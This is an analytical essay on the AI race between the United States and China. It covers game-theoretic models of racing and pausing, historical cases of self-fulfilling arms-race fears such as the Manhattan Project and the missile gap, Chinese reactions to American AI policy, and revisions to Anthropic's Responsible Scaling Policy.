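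Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much a government would have to fear losing control before a pause was in its own interest. Two countries each choose to race, with a safety level of 0.85, or to pause, with a safety level of 1. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win scores 1. The rest depends on four quantities:

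- the capability gap, Δ, which is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1 and leaves the loser of a safe race with 1 − W
- the cost of lost control, C, which both countries pay in a catastrophe
- technological uncertainty, σ.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

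Take two evenly matched countries, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone, its odds rise about 4.5 times and its chance of winning goes from 50 to 82 per cent. Racing alone is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C

This is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.59. Beyond that point, each country will pause if it expects the other to. But if the other races, a country that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning and is still exposed to the other's mistakes. By the same arithmetic, a country will pause against a racing rival only if C is above about 8.86.

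The outcomes for these two countries are therefore what Roussel and his co-authors call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In Preemption (C below 1.59), both race, and that is the only equilibrium. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any assurance. The fourth outcome, Subversion, appears when one country is well ahead. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because carelessness is its only chance. Putting larger gaps into the formulas, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, gives these ranges:

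| Frontrunner's lead, Δ | When C is low | In between | When C is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preemption, below 1.59 | Trust | Safe Harmony, above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Preemption, below 2.79 | Trust | Safe Harmony, above 4.31 |
| 0.3 | Subversion, below 3.93 | none | Safe Harmony, above 3.93 |

At a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both countries pause. The laggard raises its chance from 5 to 18 per cent by racing. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's hope that a country with a long lead would use some of it for safety. But it also means the leader's caution would not make the world safe, because the laggard would take risks.

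Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. Their equations do not support this, because σ measures uncertainty about who will win and how much a country gains by cutting corners, not about whether superintelligence is possible. In the appendix, the frontrunner's and the laggard's chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody builds superintelligence whatever σ is. When σ is close to zero, a country with even the slightest lead is sure to win, and when σ is large, the race is close to a coin toss.

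Raising σ does allow for a pause, because a country gains less from carelessness when luck matters more. When σ is 0.2, an evenly matched country that races alone raises its chance of winning only to 68 per cent, and the two thresholds drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.76 and 2.16. Real doubt about whether anyone could build superintelligence would instead shrink the possible gains and losses from racing in the same proportion, which would leave both thresholds unchanged unless racing itself was expensive.

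The paper's finding about the winner's advantage is sound, but the two charts it cites as evidence both set W at 1 and differ in σ. The first should instead be compared with the paper's chart for a W of 0.7, which has the same σ. For evenly matched countries, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers one threshold from 1.59 to 0.81 and the other from 8.86 to 5.91, so a pause is easier to sustain when countries believe less in a single dominant winner.

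W and C affect the countries' choices only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which compares the harm of losing to a rival with the harm of catastrophe. This ratio is equivalent to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With σ at 0.1, two evenly matched countries are bound to race if the ratio is above about 0.39 and bound to pause if it is below about 0.10.

The open letters, opinion polls and safety summits that Roussel and colleagues cite suggest that governments worry more about losing control than they did before 2023. But nobody has measured C for any government, so the evidence doesn't show that either superpower has crossed a threshold. In the model, one country still wins safely when both pause, so pausing doesn't mean giving up superintelligence.

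### Soon or later

A country that expects AGI in two years faces a different game from one that expects it in twenty. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) add timelines to a model in which it is certain that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each country chooses a baseline or accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, c, when AGI arrives. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

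If the countries choose only once, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and incurs a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and a trust dilemma, which the researchers call a coordination game, if the cost is larger. The model assumes that acceleration by one country brings about the full cost, so a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does. This assumption rules out anything like Safe Harmony.

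In the repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and let R be how much more a country earns per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

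h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3, c is 10 and R is 2. The bracket is then 16 − 10, or 6, and caution is stable as long as h is below 25 per cent. If each round lasts a year, countries that put the chance of AGI at 10 per cent a year could hold back, while countries that put it at 50 per cent would race. Abraham and colleagues therefore list a low chance of AGI in any round among the conditions that make cooperation easier.

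A short timeline can also favour caution. If c is 20, the bracket becomes −4. Accelerating may well earn more in the meantime, since companies with better models attract more customers, so suppose that R is −2. Caution is then stable only if h is above a third. Countries that expect AGI soon hold back because the danger is close, while those that expect it later hurry because they are thinking about next year's income. A short timeline gives more weight to the moment when AGI arrives, which favours racing only if the prize looks bigger than the danger.

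### A rival that will never stop

In a trust dilemma, the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance a technology until they choose to stop. While either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep what they have built. But neither can be sure that the other is rational rather than a "crazy type" that never stops.

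The model's illustrative numbers describe an extremely dangerous race, in which disaster would strike after one period on average. Suppose a firm takes two periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. As the chance rises above 17 per cent, two rational firms become less and less likely to race for ever.

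The 9 per cent is low because the danger is so great, and it would be higher in a less dangerous race. Even so, two firms that would both like to stop can destroy themselves because each is nearly certain that the other will never stop. That certainty is close to the third claim in the belief that an AI winner is inevitable, which is that nobody can prevent the outcome.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can help or hurt. It makes stopping first less risky, because a rational rival will soon follow, but it also gives each firm a reason to keep going until it sees the other stop. At some levels of trust, faster news at first eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop together, and stopping first becomes safe only when news is very fast. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger came from teams learning each other's strength, not from learning whether a rival had stopped.

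*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leader's capability gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, racing at full speed at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't. At intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms can settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what they expect of each other. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built.

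### What the models take for granted

The belief that somebody will build advanced AI has surprisingly little effect in these models. Armstrong, Roussel and Abraham and their colleagues all assume it, and all find conditions in which the players are careful anyway. The belief that the winner will dominate has more effect, because it makes losing worse relative to disaster. Where the prize is large and the danger modest, it can make racing the only equilibrium. Where the danger is larger, whether the players race depends on what they expect of each other, and the belief that a rival will never hold back is enough to start a race that both sides would rather avoid.

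Nobody knows which of these cases the real race resembles. That depends on how a few officials and executives judge things such as the harm from losing control of AI. We can use the models to work out what follows from those judgements, but not to check whether they are correct.

Most of the models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends this as a fair picture of America and China, but concedes that companies and smaller states may be in the race too. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams usually made the outcome worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed, according to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). So even if two governments trusted each other, they might still have a dozen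 companies to restrain.

The models also mostly leave out verification. In a trust dilemma, imperfect inspections are enough if they raise each side's confidence that the other will cooperate above the level it needs. But inspectors may also learn military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control treaties to this problem. They think superintelligence projects would be easier to inspect than most weapons, because the largest data centres are easy to spot and can be kept separate from military systems. Cheaper training methods would weaken that argument.

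Finally, these models treat each country as a single decision-maker with stable preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to think about the next election, which may reward quick results over avoiding a danger some years away. Executives also have their own reasons to hurry. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that if superintelligence arrives soon, it could let someone live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who hopes for that could see the race as a prisoner's dilemma even when their country faces a trust dilemma.

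## Can believing in an AI race bring one about?

In a trust dilemma, each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing can start a race that neither country wanted. Some researchers think American talk of beating China is having this effect.

### False beliefs that come true

A self-fulfilling belief is false or unsupported at first but causes behaviour that makes it true. The American sociologist Merton (1948) gave the idea its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, where he imagined a sound bank in 1932. Unusually many customers turn up one day, and a rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its debts. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, the bank soon can't pay. Each depositor acted sensibly, given that the others were withdrawing their money.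 Whoever started the rumour can now point to the ruined bank as proof, although it would have survived for years if nobody had doubted it.

Merton's other examples include two nations whose representatives think that war between them is "inevitable". Each nation answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, stockpiles grow, and eventually "the anticipation of war helps create the actuality". Both labels can describe the same act, and elsewhere in the essay Merton mocks the habit of renaming conduct according to who does it: I am firm, you are obstinate, he is pigheaded.

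Those two nations are in a security dilemma, where one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Uncertainty is enough to create a security dilemma, even if nobody believes anything false, because a missile bought for defence would also work for attack, and the neighbours can't see what its owner intends. But a false belief about a neighbour is especially likely to come true in these conditions, since the neighbour can't tell a frightened country from an aggressive one.

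AI is easy to misread in this way because a data centre used to train a model to find new drugs could also be used to train one to break into a rival's networks. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

With AI, the process would have four steps:

1. Officials in one country come to believe that a rival is racing for a decisive lead.
2. They speed up their own country's work, cut the rival off from chips or expertise, or do both.
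3. The rival's officials take this as an attempt to dominate them, and speed up too.
4. The first country's officials see the rival speeding up and conclude that they were right from the start.

Whether the fear comes true depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that for every unit of extra effort a country thinks its rival is making, it makes k units of its own. Country A's officials wrongly believe that country B has added 20 units, when B has added none. After that first mistake, each side sees the other's real effort. With these invented numbers, the responses are:

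| k | A's first response | B's reply | A's next response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 24 | 28.8 | 34.6 |

When k is 0.5, the alarm dies away. When k is 1, B ends up making exactly the effort that A imagined, and when k is 1.2, B makes more. If the two countries react differently, the result depends on the product of their k values, so one calm government can be enough to stop the loop. For example, if a nervous country has a k of 1.5 and a calm one has a k of 0.5, the product is 0.75. Each country's response is then three quarters of its previous one, and the race fades.

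Merton noted that a prophecy can also make people act in ways that prevent it from coming true. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on a similar effect. He warns that China could win, hoping that the warning will prompt America to build a lead so large that China gives up and accepts a deal. In terms of the example, he expects China to reduce its effort in response to a larger American one.

### The bomb that Germany didn't build

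*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two American crash programmes that grew out of mistaken beliefs about a rival. The first was the Manhattan Project. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled the Nazis, such as Leo Szilard, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb before anyone else. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that one might be possible. Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941.

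Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first nuclear chain reaction. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans didn't know this. Belfield and Ruhl think the Allied scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they could find out. If they had wrongly guessed that Germany was far from a bomb, Hitler could have become the only leader who had one.

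That defence is much weaker for the last months of 1944, when there was already good evidence that Germany had abandoned its project. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the work at Los Alamos to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, written some forty years later, he recalls reasoning that if even the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could not be about to finish first. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he was the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

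Rotblat later asked colleagues who had also been motivated by the German threat why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

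Secrecy also made it harder for Rotblat's colleagues to reconsider. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues were the people best placed to notice that the project's first purpose was gone, but they never heard that he had resigned for that reason.

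Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test of the bomb. The fear of a German bomb never came true, so the Manhattan Project isn't a pure case of Merton's process. But a race with the Soviet Union followed. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Belfield and Ruhl argue that it could not have done so as early without the American programme. Niels Bohr had told Rotblat at Los Alamos that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. By Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words. If he understood Groves correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as the reason for the project more than a year before Germany surrendered.

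### The missile gap

The second mistake began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. By the summer of 1958, American intelligence officials were predicting that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs within about three years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. According to the Washington Post, alarmists had predicted 200 or more missiles, but Kennedy learned once he was president that the Soviets had four.

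Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later disclosed that the secret estimate of 1961 listed four Soviet missiles, all at one site, Plesetsk. The United States had about 40, so the gap was ten to one in America's favour. The Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates, but other officials had sidelined the two services.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He got some of the prestige of a huge arsenal without paying for one, until the Americans built a real one. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to match advances that don't exist.

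The missile gap is closer to a case of a belief bringing about what it predicted. American officials feared a large Soviet missile force that did not exist, and hurried to build their own. Later in the 1960s the Soviets built such a force, and by the early 1970s they had more ICBMs than the United States. Someone who had believed in the gap in 1958 could then have claimed to have been right. But the American build-up was only one possible cause of the Soviet one. The Soviets had also backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they might have built more missiles anyway once they had better ones.

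Merton thought people could break such a circle only by abandoning the belief that started it, and he warned that hearing the truth is seldom enough to make them do so. In these two cases, even giving up the belief wasn't enough. Rotblat's colleagues kept working although they knew Germany had no bomb, and Kennedy's officials went on to deploy about a thousand ICBMs after learning that there was no missile gap. By then the work gave people careers and interesting problems, and they always had another reason to finish it.

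Belfield and Ruhl picked two cases in which the fear was wrong. These cases are evidence of what happens after such a mistake, but we can't infer from them how often such fears are wrong. American officials have also underestimated rivals. For example, many expected the Soviets to take much longer to build an atomic bomb than they did.

### Where the talk of an AI race came from

Researchers were already worried about the effects of race talk in 2017. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of describing AI as a race from the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety or ending up in a conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which builds on their work,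 blames the tendency to divide people into "us" and "them", and argues that the race makes cooperation less likely whether it is real or only a story.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work is more sceptical. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story that China is locked in a race to superintelligence that would give the winner lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

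In 2026 he and three co-authors traced how American technology companies had used the story, and one of them summarised the findings for Transformer. American fear of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won defence contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must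 win the AI war".

All three men stood to gain if officials believed them, which is a reason to doubt them but doesn't prove they were insincere. By May 2025 the language had spread well beyond industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing that month, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Critics now include people outside AI research. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) disputes the idea that AI is a contest one side must lose, and includes essays by the military historian Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister, Kono Taro.

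In 2017, Altman reportedly described a secret foreign programme to officials who had reason to fear one, much like the claims of a missile gap. Officials in 1961 could check those claims against satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites, but photographs could not settle whether a government intends to build superintelligence first.

### Has China been racing to superintelligence?

The Chinese government's published plans treat AI mainly as an economic tool. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and coping with an ageing population, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's article. China's March 2026 five-year plan does say that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this commits it to little. China's main economic planning body has compared AI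 to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that no single country owned. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI".

The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than its written statements. A state-led project to build AGI would probably need to gather the country's scarce advanced chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted attempt to do this. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Rendall and colleagues caution that they are describing China's public behaviour. China could be running a secret project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project,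 but the data centres it would need today would be hard to hide.

Some Chinese companies have bigger ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

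Transformer discounts these ambitions because the companies have had much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan analysis that places recent models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and its rival Moonshot AI close to the American frontier, at much lower cost to users. The funding gap is therefore less reassuring than it was, since a company that can get this close with so little money may not need an enormous budget to enter a race.

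American observers can easily confuse these ambitions with the state's. Wu runs a private company, and his plans are not Chinese policy, just as Altman's statements about superintelligence are not American policy. But the Chinese state has far more power over its companies than Washington has over OpenAI, so an American official who hears of Alibaba's roadmap has some reason to wonder whether the Chinese government approved it. Most likely, several Chinese companies want superintelligence, but their government has not yet decided to race for it.

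Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in such a race either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has repeatedly relaxed controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it thought those chips would decide which country dominated the world.

### Chip controls as a step in the loop

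In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance was part of the reason. Officials also worried about military uses of AI, and might have restricted chips even without that idea about AGI.

Controls like these slow the rival down by leaving it with fewer chips, but they also give it a reason to feel under attack and try harder. Suppose a control makes each unit of China's effort a third less productive but raises China's k from 0.8 to 1.2. Two thirds of 1.2 is 0.8, so China would respond as effectively as before, and America would have gained nothing while making its rival more hostile. If China's k stayed at 0.8, the same control would cut its effective response to about 0.53. People who argue over chip controls are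 in effect guessing how large these two effects are.

David Sacks, as White House AI czar, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China an incentive to make its own. Nvidia agreed, but it has a financial interest because it sells the chips. Anthropic took the other side in *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* (May 2026), which recommended tougher measures against China and described a future in which America kept a lead of 12 to 24 months. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized it for not proposing dialogue. China wanted to make its own chips years before the export controls, so the controls may have strengthened that wish but did not create it.

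### How Beijing read a call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published his essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony".

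The ministry treated a personal essay by Amodei, a chief executive, as evidence of what the United States wanted, although President Trump was rejecting the slowdown at about the same time. Amodei presumably saw the chip controls as a precaution that would make it safe for America to slow down, but the ministry took them to be the point of the essay and so read a "defensive" move, in Merton's terms, as an "offensive" one.

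Chinese commentators made the same argument at greater length in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei contradicted himself in the essay by accepting that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen America's lead over China. The criticism is fair, because it is hard to ask a rival to join in restraint while trying to keep it behind.

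Two days later, Qi gathered experts who argued that Amodei's wish to slow down and the Trump administration's refusal were a single policy intended to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no American company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." If Chinese leaders believe this, they have no reason to slow down, and American officials who see China carrying on will take it as proof that China would never have stopped. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans always assume others will treat them the way they would treat others. American critics of the race story have suggested much the same thing. Transformer describes American policymakers as having projected their own dreams and fears about AGI onto China.

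The Global Times chooses its experts, and the commerce ministry would have condemned tighter chip controls whatever it privately believed, so their statements are better evidence of China's official position than of its leaders' fears. The same officials also said they wanted to cooperate. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in response to the slowdown debate that "vicious competition" served nobody's interests. There are also some signs of genuine fear. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that China was publicly championing open AI while privately worrying about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model it could not use.

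The change among Chinese technologists may matter more, because many of them had liked and trusted their American counterparts. Zhang writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that many grew up believing they shared technological ideals and business sense with American researchers, and are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. After the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu posted his attack on Anthropic, most replies on Chinese technology forums supported him, and some called the company "techno-fascist". Zhang thinks the people in China who have the closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates the Americans.

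Zhang thinks part of the trouble is that Chinese observers find American sincerity hard to believe. At a conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years Amodei's view that democracy is better than dictatorship and AI brings enormous power, so democracies must stay ahead. The man asked whether there was really nothing more to it. Political analysts in Beijing look for the real motive in company accounts and opinion polls, and tend to suspect a coordinated plot. After Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, the Chinese site 36Kr concluded that Anthropic was invoking China to win a dispute with the Pentagon. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that another columnist thought Anthropic's boast of tracing queries to individual researchers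 at Chinese labs was the best advertisement anyone could write for open-source models.

These reactions are good evidence that Chinese readers take American precautions as hostile, although angry people are more likely to comment on forums. They are not yet evidence that China has sped up in response. Nobody has shown that a Chinese company trained a larger model, or that the Chinese government spent more, because of what Amodei wrote.

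American talk of an AI race may also help bring one about less directly, by weakening the people in China who would prefer to hold back, even if it doesn't persuade anyone to speed up. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai. The China specialist Samm Sacks, who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

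### Would there be a race anyway?

If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will race whatever they believe about each other, and changing how people talk will not help. There are good reasons to think some kind of race would exist without the rhetoric. OpenAI's founders started the company because they feared Google, and American AI companies have competed with one another ever since. Better models bring in customers and investors in both China and America. China's 2017 plan came before most of the American speeches about a race. Belfield and Ruhl, who warn about imaginary races, accept that China and Russia pose real threats.

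Commercial competition may not lead to a race for permanent dominance, though. Two companies competing for customers can both survive, and a government can make rules for both of them. Once officials believe that the winning country will control the loser, they have a reason to exempt their own companies from the rules and to treat the other country's success as an attack. Commerce may therefore explain most of the speed of AI development, and race rhetoric may explain why governments find it so hard to slow down.

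The narrowing gap between the United States and China shows how hard it is to tell whether belief in an AI race helps bring one about. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl dismissed warnings of an "AI gap" because the United States and its allies still dominated chips, important research and talent. According to Qi, the 2026 Stanford AI Index put the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones in overall performance. This narrowing is consistent with three explanations. People who warned about China will say they were right, critics of the rhetoric can say that the chip controls and the hostility spurred China on, and someone who credits commerce can say that Chinese companies just wanted to sell good products.

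The timing of China's spending on AI might help show whether American hostility or commerce drives it. If hostility does, spending should rise after new export controls and hostile speeches, and if commerce does, it should rise after breakthroughs that customers want. But the first big controls came in October 2022 and ChatGPT came out the next month, so the most obvious test can't separate the two explanations.

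What China spends money on may be more informative. Companies looking for customers would spend it on cheap models and practical uses, where most of China's effort has gone, according to Transformer's article. A government that came to fear an American superintelligence would be more likely to concentrate chips, stop its companies from giving away their best models, and move researchers into secret work. Such a shift soon after an American escalation, with no commercial reason, would be strong evidence for the loop.

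Merton described a third kind of test. White trade unionists in America had excluded black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. In industries where unions began to admit them, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which was evidence that exclusion had caused it. The equivalent for AI would be to relax the pressure on China and see whether its government became less interested in matching America. The looser restrictions on chip sales are a weak version of this test, because prominent Americans still demand tighter controls and Chinese officials may expect those controls to return. China could also use the extra chips to develop AI faster, and a more cautious government might do the same.

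The best evidence would be records of what Chinese leaders said to one another when they decided how much to spend, but outsiders may not see those for decades. American officials could at least test their own belief sooner by writing down in advance what China would have to do to convince them that it wasn't racing. If they can't think of anything, no evidence about China will change their minds.

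## What happens to safety precautions when the aim is to win?

Testing an AI model for dangers and protecting it from theft take time and money, so someone who wants to win a race has a reason to do less of both. Mathematical models of this tradeoff predict that many competitors will. Some developers and government departments have put their precautions in writing, so when they revise them, we can see what they dropped and what reason they gave.

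### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) assigned models to safety levels, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the better Anthropic had to protect it against theft and misuse. The company promised to pause training or delay release if it could build models faster than it could protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

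In a footnote, Anthropic said that to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not use other companies' dangerous models to excuse one of its own. The only exception was an extreme emergency. For example, if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting the authorities.

By May 2025 the exception was wider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to pausing training if security was inadequate. But if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, and thereby put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge how large the total risk was and press the American government to regulate.

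In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* and moved the argument about rivals from a footnote to the introduction. It attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to doing the latter alone.

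| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection isn't ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training until security is adequate | Delay in some situations, depending on rivals |
| A rival's model is dangerous | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Might lower its own safeguards | No promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a large research team. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it can too. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless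 rival, the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* is similarly careful only when its lead is comfortable.

The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under the 2025 rules, if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The 2026 rules require a delay only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and the company concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information. Because companies keep their unreleased models secret, Anthropic will probably be unsure most of the time.

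According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new rules as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected to want the wrong thing once he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, since it matters only when the company would rather not keep it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) included a statement that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where the rules didn't require it. That statement may well be sincere, but it leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

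GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, found that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause but had not lowered any of its current safeguards. The promise was about future models, and Anthropic gave it up because it feared a situation that, it wrote in February, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. Its rivals, having read this, have less reason to expect that Anthropic will stop, and that expectation matters in a trust dilemma.

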